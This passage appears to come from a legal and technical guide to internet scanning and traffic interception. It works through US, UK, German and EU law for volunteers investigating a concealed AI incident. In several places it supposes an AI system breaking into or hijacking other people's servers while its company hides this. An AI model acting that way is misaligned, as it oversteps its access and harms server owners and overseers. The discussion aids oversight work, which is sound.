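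Later evidence is less reassuring. For *On the Origin of Scanning* (2020), Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues ran simultaneous scans from universities in five countries and from Censys. The universities persistently missed an average of 0.68% of web servers when they scanned from one address. Censys, which scans far more often, missed 5% of unencrypted web servers and 2.4% of encrypted ones. Two hosting companies blocked Censys from more than 99.99% of their machines. One of them was the main reason Censys could not see 43% of the web servers in Bangladesh. Governments owned 40% of the networks that blocked Censys. Censys has since changed and expanded the addresses it scans from, so it may now miss a different share of servers.

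Wan and colleagues also found that spreading a scan over 64 addresses helped avoid automatic blocking. One German university's network answered every scanner for the first two hours, then blocked all but the one using 64 addresses. Following the rule about spreading the load therefore improves coverage, though partly by keeping the scan below the threshold at which a network's defences detect it.

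### When the target is one network

The reassuring results from 2014 are averages over the whole internet, so they barely change when one small network is missing. If a company with 300 encrypted web servers had disappeared from the Michigan survey of 27.9 million, the total would have fallen by about 0.001%, but an independent observer interested in that company would have lost all of the survey's data on it.

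Exclusions aren't random either, because networks that opt out are clearly much busier than average. Of the addresses that opted out of the Michigan scans, 28% had been seen hosting an encrypted website at some point, whereas about 1% of all addresses answer such a scan, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A company hiding an incident also has an extra reason to opt out.

However, a company can hide only some addresses by opting out of scans. Censys requires proof of control over an address block or domain, so a company that rents machines from a cloud provider usually cannot exclude their addresses. It has even less claim to a server its AI system has broken into. It can most easily exclude its own addresses, where outside scans reveal little anyway. The greater risk for an observer is that the AI system uses a hosting company that blocks scanners for unrelated reasons.

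Honouring opt-outs therefore limits the observer less than it seems to, particularly since a company can hide without the scanner's cooperation. Microsoft, Censys and Georgia Tech publish the addresses they scan from, and a firewall can drop traffic from all of them. The rule that scanners identify themselves limits the observer more, because it makes this blocking easy and also warns the company. If a group announced that it was looking for servers used in AI break-ins, the people responsible would know what to take offline.

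The observer can avoid some of this by searching data that others have collected. This sends nothing to the target and follows the advice to check existing sources first. Suppose the five volunteers learn from a victim's logs that a break-in came from a rented server with an unusual cryptographic key. They could search Censys's data to see where else that key has appeared. But Censys restricts data on attackers' servers because criminals could misuse it. It gives free access to independent researchers who have a clear plan and intend to publish. However, it finds applicants without a public record hard to assess, and may give them delayed or partial data.

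If the volunteers have to scan, they could scan the whole internet for the key and truthfully describe the project as a survey of servers that use it. The company would receive the same probe as everyone else and might not realise that anyone suspected it. Scanning the whole internet takes up to 65,536 times as many probes as scanning one network of 65,536 addresses, so it is in tension with the rule against scanning more than necessary. The larger scan is easier to justify if the volunteers don't know where the other servers are.

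An anonymous scan is harder to defend. The exceptions that Durumeric and his colleagues describe involve known threat actors. A server already linked to a break-in is close to that category, but a company that is merely under suspicion is not. Its administrators couldn't tell an anonymous scan of their whole network from preparations for an attack, and they would have nobody to call if a probe crashed something. Ignoring an explicit opt-out could also weaken the volunteers' legal position if a court later had to decide whether they had permission.

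## When is probing someone else's computer a crime?

Most countries make it a crime to access somebody else's computer without permission. Legislators usually had burglary in mind when they wrote these computer-misuse laws. The comparison works well for using a stolen password but less well for scanning. People who scan don't ask permission, but a machine that answers any stranger is more like a shop than a private house. An independent observer who finds a suspicious server needs to know how closely they may legally examine it. A scan of the whole internet reaches nearly every country, so many of these laws can apply to one project.

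### The American statute, element by element

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, codified in the U.S. Code at *Title 18, § 1030* (2015). It protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including some computers abroad. In practice, that includes at least every computer that connects to the internet. Four of the Act's offences matter most to people who send probes.

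| Offence | What the person does | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information | 1 year; 5 years if done for financial gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends code or a command and intentionally causes damage | 10 years if a listed harm results, otherwise 1 year; more if someone is seriously hurt |
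| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage | 5 years if a listed harm results, otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even by accident | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more computers, interference with medical care, and a threat to public health or safety. Attempts are crimes too.

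The Act doesn't define "access". The Supreme Court has since adopted its technical sense, entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. Someone who sends a packet only to find out whether a port is open arguably enters nothing, though a prosecutor could reply that the machine had to process and answer the packet. Obtaining information is easier to prove, because even the name of a server's software is information.

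Under the Act, a person causes "damage" by corrupting data, programs or systems, or by making them unavailable. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and any revenue lost because service was interrupted.

If a probe accidentally crashes a router, as one of Censys's probes did, (a)(5)(A) doesn't apply because the sender didn't intend any damage. Accidental damage can be a crime under (a)(5)(C), but only if the sender accessed the router without authorisation. The Act doesn't define "without authorization" either, and most arguments about scanning are about what it means.

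### Gates that are up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. The man who asked him was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

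In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The dispute was largely about the word "so". Under the Act, people exceed authorised access when they use their access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered every restriction on how and why a person may obtain the information, including workplace rules about purpose. The majority read "so" as referring only to the method just described in the Act, using a computer that the person may access. Someone who may open a folder therefore doesn't commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. The Court added that the government's reading would turn millions of people into criminals for things like reading the news on a work computer.

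The Court described the test for both insiders and outsiders as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it, but it didn't settle what counts as a gate. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to read the Act narrowly, discusses two footnotes that seem to support different answers. One leaves open whether limits in contracts and policies count, or only technical ones. The next suggests that the test may depend on authentication, such as a password check. Kerr prefers the authentication test and would have courts distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps", though he admits that the line can be subtle.

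The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has come closest to applying this to machines that are open to everyone. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), a data company had used automated programs to copy public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, which ordered it to stop and used technical measures to block it. The court divided computers into those open to the public, those that require authorisation the visitor has, and those that require authorisation the visitor lacks. It put public LinkedIn profiles in the open category, where "without authorization" makes little sense because nobody needs authorisation. Refusing entry to one visitor would then be a ban, which is different from the break-in that Congress had in mind.

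This reasoning gives scanners limited help. The court was deciding on a preliminary injunction, so it found only that hiQ had raised a "serious question", and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to agree. LinkedIn also publishes its profiles for people to read, whereas the owner of a factory controller may have put it on the public internet by mistake, and it will still respond to strangers. Kerr's test seems the most workable for someone scanning such devices, because they can tell whether a machine requires a password but not what its owner intended.

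HiQ still lost, because the trial court found in November 2022 that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, a civil matter that doesn't depend on the CFAA.

### Two port scans in court

Scott Moulton maintained computers for an emergency call centre in Cherokee County, Georgia. While setting up a connection between the centre and a local police department, he worried that it would make the centre less secure. Without asking, he scanned the ports of servers that a competitor, VC3, ran for the city, and tested how fast they handled data. After VC3 noticed, the county ended its relationship with Moulton, and police arrested him for attempted computer trespass. He sued VC3 for defamation, and VC3 countersued under the CFAA and Georgia's computer-crime law.

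In November 2000, a federal court ruled against VC3 under both laws, according to Samson's summary in *Scott Moulton and Network Installation Computer Services, Inc. v. VC3*. Any slowdown had been "negligible at best", and VC3's programs and information had stayed available. The court held that the money VC3 spent investigating the scan did not count as damage.

The case doesn't prove that port scanning is legal in the United States, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The court ruled on damage, which the offence of obtaining information under (a)(2) doesn't require. Congress also rewrote the relevant definitions in 2001. The Act now lists the cost of responding to an offence as a loss, and a victim can sue over loss without proving damage. A company in VC3's position could therefore try to claim its investigation costs today. It would still have to show that the scan violated the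 Act, and usually that its losses reached $5,000 in a year. It would also have to address *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court tied both damage and loss to technological harm.

Finland's Supreme Court reached a different result in April 2003, in the case of a 17-year-old who had scanned a large bank's network in 1998, looking for a way in, and failed to find one. The court convicted him of attempted computer break-in and ordered him to pay about $12,000 for the bank's forensic investigation. His purpose explains much of the difference. Moulton was checking the security of a connection he had to set up, whereas the Finnish court treated the scan as the first step of a break-in. Someone surveying the whole internet is closer to Moulton. But the packets would look the same in all three cases, so anyone running a scan has good reason to write down its purpose before starting.

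### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, defines such research by three conditions:

1. The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in good faith.
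2. They work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
3. They use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or its users, safer.

Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify as good-faith security research. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it also listed conduct that isn't enough by itself for federal charges, such as using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them or breaking a website's terms of service. Prosecutors have to consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA.

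The policy was clearly written for people who find bugs. An observer looking for a concealed AI incident wants to know what an AI system did, which may have nothing to do with a flaw in the computer they are examining. They could argue that an AI system breaking into other people's machines is itself a security problem, and that exposing it protects users. But the word "solely" makes this argument difficult for anyone who also wants to hold the company to account.

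The policy also treats explicit refusals more strictly than the *hiQ* decision does. Once someone has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the owner, the department regards any later access as unauthorised. The manual makes no exception for public websites. A clear enough opt-out request to a scanner could have the same effect, so an observer who ignores one takes a legal risk even in the western states.

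Under the manual, the policy only guides government attorneys, and even someone who meets every condition cannot rely on it in litigation. The department could also withdraw the policy. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could charge someone for a scan that its predecessor would not have prosecuted.

The policy also doesn't bind anyone outside the federal government, including foreign prosecutors. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that it has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized this limit in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) and warned that some state hacking laws are even broader than the federal one. Georgia's law, for instance, covered any interference with a computer program or data.

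### False names and fraud law

Some observers can learn more by pretending to be somebody else, for example by opening an account with an AI company under an invented name. The Justice Department's policy covers only the CFAA, and deception may violate other laws. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, ran into this problem while planning a study of age checks on websites. They wanted participants to wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. They took care to avoid unauthorised access to any system, but lawyers at a legal clinic helped them see that fraud law was the bigger obstacle.

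The broadest of these laws is the federal wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison. State and federal laws also prohibit identity fraud. Xiao and her co-authors argue that these laws could affect many research methods, including fake accounts, false email addresses, spoofed locations and misleading prompts to AI models. They also worry that governments may want to discourage research into their own conduct and have the power to prosecute the researchers. That could matter if a state were hiding the incident.

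The legal risk depends largely on what the observer gains from the deception. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so someone who uses a false name to read free pages has a strong defence. That defence is weaker if they use the name to avoid paying for a service. Using forged or borrowed government identity documents is the riskiest, because it can be an offence in itself.

### British and German law, and the treaties behind them

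The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the American statute. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function, intend to gain access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. They don't have to succeed, and the computer doesn't need a password or any other protection. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they will, and carries a maximum of ten years. The Act has no defence for well-meant research, though reformers have proposed one.

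Taken literally, section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 might cover much scanning, but prosecutors must prove that the person knew they lacked authority, and the courts accept implied consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court said that the owner of a computer that can receive email ordinarily consents to receiving it, but not to a flood of messages meant to disrupt the computer. The same reasoning should protect an ordinary connection to a public server.

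Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, gave money through a charity's website after the 2004 tsunami. He then suspected that the site was a fake and sent it a request that tested for a common weakness. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400 plus costs, even though he had caused no damage and the judge accepted that he meant no harm.

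Section 202a of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to gain access to data by circumventing its protection, if the data is not intended for the person and is specially protected against unauthorised access. Section 202b covers intercepting non-public transmissions. Section 202c covers preparing for either offence, for example by obtaining passwords or making software for the purpose. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Section 202c covers programs only if their makers intend them for crime. Critics had feared that it would criminalise ordinary security tools. A general scanner such as ZMap should therefore be legal to own under the ruling. Sections 303a and 303b cover altering data and sabotaging computers, and neither requires circumventing any protection.

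International law lets countries define illegal access differently. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires countries to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right", but lets them limit the offence to people who infringe security measures or act with dishonest intent. Germany uses the security option and the UK doesn't. The convention's explanatory report adds that using a system open to the public is access with right, and that merely sending a message or file to a system isn't access. A 2013 EU directive only requires member states to criminalise access that infringes a security measure, and they can exempt minor cases.

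Article 7 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats the Budapest Convention's wording almost exactly, including the optional limits. The UN convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. Neither treaty requires countries to exempt researchers, so their protection depends on each country's laws.

### What German lawyers and server operators think

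In *Where Are the Red Lines?* (2024), Hantke, Roth and colleagues examined how German law applies to scanning websites for security flaws. In early 2023 they held 23 interviews with nine legal experts, ten operators and five members of conference ethics committees, and then surveyed 119 operators. In both the interviews and the survey, they described five imaginary researchers and asked what each could acceptably do.

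One lawyer called the field a "legal gray zone". The only safe approach would be to get every operator's consent, which the lawyer considered infeasible for a large scan. As of August 2023, the experts knew of no published German judgment on such research. A prosecutor said that no German criminal court had ever sentenced a well-meaning hacker, because prosecutors had closed the few cases before trial. Another expert warned that an unfriendly prosecutor could still open an investigation and seize the researcher's equipment.

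In January 2024 a local court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 under section 202a of the German criminal code. While solving a problem for a client, he had found a database password stored in readable form inside a company's software. He used it to log in, discovered that he could see other customers' data, and reported the leak. A regional court upheld the conviction that November. So even a badly kept password can count as the special protection that section 202a requires, and good intentions are not a defence.

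The experts saw civil liability as the larger risk. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, a person who unlawfully damages someone's property has to pay for the damage, even if they were only negligent. An operator could claim the cost of repairs, sales lost while a site was down, and perhaps customers lost through a damaged reputation. Prosecutors consider good motives when deciding whether to bring a case, but such motives make little difference to a claim for compensation.

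The operators were more accepting of scanning than the law is. About 57% were comfortable or somewhat comfortable with academic researchers scanning their servers for flaws, and about a third were uncomfortable, though their answers depended on the scanning method.

| What the imaginary researcher does | Operators comfortable | View of most legal experts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a database pause briefly, to reveal a flaw | 69.7% | Low risk, though a strict reading could make it data manipulation |
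| Looks for well-known files exposed by mistake | 67.2% | Probably legal if nothing protects the files |
| Changes an account number in a request, to see another user's data | 66.4% | Probably not a hacking offence, but data protection law applies |
| Sends a malformed request that crashes a server | 54.6% | Depends on whether the researcher expected the crash; civil liability likely if negligent |
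| Stores test code on a site, where visitors' browsers run it | 39.5% | Probably illegal |

These percentages are probably too high for operators in general. Hantke, Roth and colleagues sent 200,000 emails, of which about 41,000 didn't bounce, and only about 0.3% of the operators they may have reached completed the survey. Operators who care about security were more likely to reply. The questions were also about academics, and operators might be less patient with five volunteers who have no university to vouch for them. Two of the interviewed operators said that if a scan caused serious harm, their company's lawyers would make them file a criminal complaint no matter who ran the scan.

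### Countries that protect researchers

A few countries protect researchers by law. Belgium has done so since 2023, and its 2024 cybersecurity law sets the current conditions. Researchers may look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they intend no fraud or harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm a flaw. They must send a short report to the owner and the national CSIRT within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish the flaw without the CSIRT's consent. They also need a written agreement before probing some sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services.

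Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher's only aim must be to find vulnerabilities that they didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not profit beyond their normal pay, and must immediately report any vulnerability they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The law rules out methods such as flooding a server with traffic, tricking staff, stealing passwords and installing malware. Researchers must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

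Both laws offer much better protection than a promise from prosecutors, since a defendant can rely on them in court. But they are designed for people who want to work with the system's owner to fix a problem, and are poorly suited to an observer investigating a cover-up. Reporting within a day to the company that runs the AI system would warn it, and the Belgian rule would then let a government agency decide when the observer may publish the flaw. The exemptions also can't protect the observer from prosecution in another country if the server is there.

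### From connecting to a port to testing a flaw

The table grades five acts by how likely each is to be a crime. The grades apply to an observer who has no permission, causes no damage and isn't preparing a break-in. They are rough, since few courts have ruled on the milder acts.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a port | Low | Low | Low |
| Reading a banner, the greeting that a server sends to anyone who connects | Low | Low | Low |
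| Opening an unlisted page that has no password | Low to medium | Medium | Low, unless the address is very hard to guess |
| Trying a default password | High | High, even if it fails | High if it works |
| Testing a flaw | High, though the 2022 policy may help | High | Medium to high, depending on the test |

Most internet-wide surveys connect to ports and read banners, which involves only what a machine offers to every visitor. The main danger is that someone mistakes the observer for an intruder, as the county police apparently did with Moulton. Rapid7's *Legal Considerations for Widespread Scanning*, written when the security company began its own scans in 2013, gives largely the same advice as the ZMap team's rules from that year. The advice predates *Van Buren*, which narrowed the law, but it is still sensible.

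The law is least certain about unlisted pages. Under the *hiQ* reasoning, a page without a password is open to the public even if nobody links to it. But Rapid7 describes how a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer in 2012 after an associate's script collected iPad users' email addresses from AT&T servers without password protection. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, and didn't decide whether the access was unauthorized. In the UK, an observer who guesses the address of an obviously private page may know that the owner wouldn't consent. The German experts mostly thought that wanting to keep something secret isn't enough to protect it, but that a long random address might work like a password.

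The legal risk rises sharply when an observer tries a password. A default password gives little protection, but the Department of Justice says that a barrier can show that someone knew they weren't allowed in even if it failed to keep them out. A failed attempt is still a crime in the United States, and in the UK it can amount to the full offence. German law doesn't punish attempts under section 202a, so an observer who guesses wrong may escape punishment there, but the Jülich case suggests that logging in with a correct guess is a crime.

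Testing a flaw can mean anything from causing a harmless pause to taking over a machine. American prosecutors may decline a case if the tester really was doing security research. A British court would probably follow the approach used to convict Cuthbert. In Germany, the test's legality depends on whether it gets around a protection or changes data, and most of the experts thought a brief pause does neither.

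Suppose the five volunteers find a server with the same unusual cryptographic key as the one used in a break-in. They can connect to it and record its greeting with little risk in any of the three countries. If the server requires a password to go further, they should stop and find out whose machine it is. An AI system may have hijacked it from a business that knows nothing about the incident, in which case the business can give them permission to look inside. If the AI company rents the server, the hosting provider may own the hardware but have no right to let strangers into a customer's files. The volunteers would then do better to send the provider their evidence and ask it to investigate.

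## When does recording traffic count as illegal interception?

Recording traffic can be illegal interception even if the observer never enters anyone's computer and breaks no computer-misuse law. Legislators first defined interception with telephone calls in mind, when a conversation was easy to distinguish from the number dialled. In the United States, that distinction still determines which of two statutes applies to a recording and how severe the penalty can be, although internet traffic is harder to divide this way.

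### The Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap statute

Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which covers the contents of communications, in 1968 and extended it to electronic communications in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication can go to prison for up to five years. The same penalty applies to attempting an interception, getting someone else to do it, or disclosing or using the contents while knowing they came from an illegal interception. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device, and contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning".

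The victims can also sue, and a court may award each of them $10,000 or more without proof of loss. An engineer offered to copy a link with 20,000 customers for the five volunteers. At $10,000 per customer, the theoretical damages would be $200 million, though judges can award much less. The volunteers would still risk prosecution if they encouraged the engineer, even if he did all the copying himself.

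Researchers would be in a better legal position if someone sent them a recording than if they intercepted the traffic themselves. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, because he had played no part in the interception and the call concerned a matter of public importance.

The Pen/Trap statute covers traffic data. It is named after pen registers, which recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone, and trap and trace devices, which identified incoming callers. In 2001 Congress widened both definitions to include any device or process that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". Packet headers fit that description well, and software that turns passing packets into flow records probably counts as such a device or process. The U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace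 Devices* (2024) requires a court order to use one, and knowingly using one without an order carries a maximum sentence of one year. Only government lawyers and law enforcement officers can apply for the order, so an independent observer has to rely on an exception.

Both statutes concern the capture of communications in transit. A separate law, the Stored Communications Act, governs what providers may disclose from stored records.

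### Where content begins

In *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically* (2008), Burstein warned researchers that the legal distinction between traffic data and content doesn't match the technical distinction between packet headers and payloads. An email's "To" and "From" lines are inside the packet's payload, yet courts treat them as addressing information. Lawyers commonly regard the subject line, which is also in the payload, as content.

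Web addresses raise the same problem. An IP address shows roughly which site someone visited, but a full URL can show which page they read or what they typed into a search box. In *United States v. Forrester*, a federal appeals court allowed the government to collect, without a search warrant, the IP addresses a drug suspect had contacted. The court added in a footnote that collecting URLs "might be more constitutionally problematic", since a URL identifies the particular article a person reads on a newspaper's website. The footnote was a remark about the Constitution, not a ruling on the Wiretap Act, but its reasoning carries over easily because a URL that ends in the name of a disease reveals something about the substance of the request.

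The Third Circuit applied the Act to web tracking in *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2015). Internet users had sued Google and other advertising companies for tracking their browsing, and the court found that, if the users' account was true, the companies had acquired at least some content. According to a commentary in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the test is "contextual with respect to each communication", so the same information can be traffic data in one communication and content in another. For instance, a telephone number is addressing information when a caller dials it and content when she reads it out to a friend. The court declined to say exactly where the line between traffic data and content falls. In 2014, another appeals court had held that the page addresses Facebook passed to advertisers were not content, but accepted that a URL containing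 search terms might be.

Someone recording an encrypted connection will rarely capture a full URL, because encryption hides everything after the site's name. They will still capture the encrypted payload, which seems to count as content even if they can't read it. The Wiretap Act's rules for police refer to an "intercepted communication" in a code that no expert has yet been available to interpret, which suggests that interception happens when the communication is recorded. An observer who wants to stay clear of the Act should therefore avoid copying any payloads, encrypted or not.

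Even headers can reveal what a message is about. The attack described earlier often infers the topic of an encrypted chatbot response from packet sizes, without decrypting it. A prosecutor could argue that the topic fits the definition of contents because it is information about the message's substance. A classifier that identifies only which AI agent someone is using seems safer, since a product's name reveals little about what a message means.

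### Network operators and people who consent

The provider exception to the Wiretap Act lets a network operator's employees and agents intercept communications in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to provide the service or to protect the operator's rights or property. The Pen/Trap exception is broader. It lets the operator record traffic data to run and test its service, and also to protect its users from abuse.

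A university's security staff could record an AI agent's attack on the university's own servers. An engineer who copies all the traffic on a link because he suspects one customer of attacking outsiders has a much weaker case. His employer doesn't need the recording to run its service, and copying traffic to protect outsiders isn't part of his normal work.

Burstein considers the provider exception the closest thing researchers have to a research exception. To use it, they need to work closely with the people responsible for the network's security on a project that could help protect that network. A visiting researcher who only has permission to record traffic is probably not doing the operator's work.

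The Wiretap Act also allows interception if one party consents beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort, a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. Some states are stricter, and Burstein cites California as one that requires consent from both sides. The Pen/Trap statute has a consent exception too, but its wording covers only recording by a provider whose user has agreed.

Researchers recording traffic at a campus gateway can't practically ask every user for consent. Universities often tell users in a login notice that they monitor the network, but Burstein found it unclear whether such notices cover large-scale packet recording for research. Users who expect the university to look for viruses haven't clearly agreed to let a doctoral student keep a week of their traffic.

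One-party consent is more useful when an observer is already working with a victim. Suppose a business thinks an AI system is breaking into its server. The business can let the five volunteers record messages between the server and the intruder, and federal law doesn't require the intruder's consent. The volunteers would have to record only that server's traffic, because the business can't consent on behalf of employees who use the same connection for private messages.

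### Why honeypots are safer than taps

Under the federal Wiretap Act, a party to a communication can record it without anyone else's permission. This is the main legal advantage of a honeypot, because an intruder's commands are addressed to the owner's machine and the owner can record all of them. Someone who taps a link records communications between other people, and needs a different exception to cover each exchange.

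Honeypot owners seem to keep this protection even though honeypots depend on deception. In the Google case, users complained that the companies had got around their browsers' privacy settings. The Third Circuit still rejected the wiretap claim because the browsers had sent their requests directly to the companies' servers, which made the companies parties to the communication. Midpage's *In re Google Inc. Cookie*, a summary of the case, notes that a claim under California's wiretap law failed for the same reason. The state's consent rule therefore threatens honeypots less than it first appears to.

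In 2020 the Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of who is a party to a communication. It held that Facebook couldn't claim to be a party if its code made users' browsers secretly send it copies of their requests to other websites. An ordinary honeypot is safe on either view because it is the real destination. A honeypot that passes messages on may not be, because the users are communicating with someone else. The researcher who discarded the data that a botnet had routed through a vulnerable machine was therefore wise.

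The Pen/Trap statute has no exception for parties to a communication. Read literally, it might criminalize logging the addresses of incoming visitors, which almost everyone who runs a website does. A federal court in Minnesota rejected that reading in 2009, in a case about an investigator who recorded the IP addresses of people sharing music. It reasoned that the internet couldn't function if computers were forbidden to record the addresses of those contacting them. Other courts don't have to follow this decision, though a prosecutor seems very unlikely to test the point against someone running a honeypot. The same argument applies to network telescopes, whose owners record only what arrives at addresses they control.

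Burstein cites Richard Salgado, who concluded that the safest arrangement was to build honeypots into a working network. The owner can then also rely on the provider exception, because the honeypot helps protect the real machines around it. A separate rule on intercepting computer trespassers' communications protects only people acting for the government.

### Open Wi-Fi

The Wiretap Act also exempts communications on a system configured to make them "readily accessible to the general public". Posts on an open web forum clearly qualify. A café's Wi-Fi network without a password is the difficult case, where anyone nearby with suitable equipment can record what customers send.

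Innovatio, a company that owned Wi-Fi patents, sued hotels, cafés and supermarkets that it accused of infringing them. Its technicians collected evidence by recording packets on laptops inside these businesses, and the packets could include customers' emails and passwords. In *In re Innovatio IP Ventures, LLC Patent Litigation* (2012), Judge Holderman approved, at Innovatio's request, a version of this method in which modified software overwrote the payloads before anyone saw them.

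Holderman wasn't persuaded that overwriting the messages prevented an interception. The Wiretap Act doesn't require a permanent recording, and people may hold back online if they know that a stranger can acquire their messages even briefly. He also refused to assume that the customers had consented, although some businesses made them waive privacy rights before connecting. But he didn't have to settle these points, because he found that anything sent over an unencrypted public network fell under the Act's exception for communications "readily accessible to the general public". A suitable adapter cost $698, a basic one $198, and the software was free. Holderman accepted that most customers probably had no idea how exposed they were, but he considered this irrelevant to the wording of the exception.

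The other leading case began with Google's Street View cars. *Limits of the Federal Wiretap Act's Ability to Protect against Wi-Fi Sniffing* (Potnuru, 2012) reports that the cars collected about 600 gigabytes of payload data from open Wi-Fi networks while photographing streets between 2007 and 2010. Google said the collection was accidental. When people sued, it relied on a definition in the Act under which a "radio communication" generally counts as readily accessible unless it is encrypted or falls into one of a few other categories. Wi-Fi uses radio waves, so Google argued that intercepting unencrypted Wi-Fi traffic was legal.

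The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Willamette Law Online's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2013) explains that the court read "radio communication" in its ordinary sense, as something mostly auditory and broadcast, which excludes data on a Wi-Fi network. In its original opinion, in September 2013, the court also concluded that Wi-Fi data wasn't readily accessible in the ordinary sense, because the signal doesn't reach far and most people lack the expertise to decode it. *Ben Joffe v. Google*, by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief against Google, records that the court dropped this second conclusion when it amended the opinion that December.

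The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Holderman assumed that the radio definition didn't apply, as the Ninth Circuit later held, and then decided the ordinary-meaning question, which the Ninth Circuit eventually left open. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit's abandoned reasoning shows that judges can see the same facts differently.

His test based on the price of equipment is also too broad. Someone can buy a hidden microphone for less than $198, but that doesn't make conversations in a living room accessible to the public. Potnuru wants courts to weigh what users expect and the specialised tools and knowledge that sniffing requires. On the other hand, the exception refers to how a system is configured, and the owner of an open network didn't set a password. An observer shouldn't rely on either side winning.

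An observer who only wants to know which Wi-Fi networks exist can avoid recording payloads by using an active scanner. It sends out a short signal and records only the replies, in which nearby access points give basic identifying information, as they do when a phone looks for a connection. A passive scanner listens to all Wi-Fi traffic within range and can pick up payloads, as Google's did.

Holderman also declined to apply the Pen/Trap statute to Wi-Fi sniffing, which the defendants had addressed in a single paragraph. Every Wi-Fi device has to read the addresses on nearby packets to find the ones meant for it, so applying the statute would make everyone on a shared network an offender. He also doubted that a device capable of collecting content could be a pen register. If he was right, ordinary packet-capture software might fall outside the statute, a result Congress is very unlikely to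 have intended when it widened the definition in 2001.

### No exception for research

*Legal issues surrounding monitoring during network research* (Sicker, Ohm and Grunwald, 2007) found no exception or safe harbour for scientific or academic research in any of the US federal laws on network monitoring. The paper grew out of a 2007 conversation in which a law professor who had once prosecuted computer crime told two computer scientists that the measurements they were planning might break federal law. Burstein also found no research exception in 2008, and noted that American medical privacy law, by contrast, gives researchers ways to obtain records even without each patient's consent.

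Congress has amended both statutes since then without adding a research exception. The main change, in 2018, concerned orders from foreign governments. PolicyRisk's *General prohibition on pen register and trap and trace device use; exception*, a copy of the Pen/Trap provision updated in April 2026, still lists only the provider and consent exceptions. A copy of the U.S. Code checked in August 2026 has the same definition of "contents" that Burstein used. A separate, temporary 2015 law authorised organisations to monitor their own systems for security purposes, or another organisation's with its written consent. That may suit a security company working for a client, but not an independent observer, who has no client to give consent.

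Traffic research can be legal even though the law has no exception for it, but a researcher's good purpose isn't enough. The project must also fit a rule that Congress wrote for people other than researchers.

### European and British law

Article 5 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications on public networks without the users' consent. The prohibition also covers "the related traffic data", so an observer who discards payloads and keeps only headers still needs consent or legal authority. In the United States, doing so may reduce the offence from one with a maximum sentence of five years to one with a maximum of one year.

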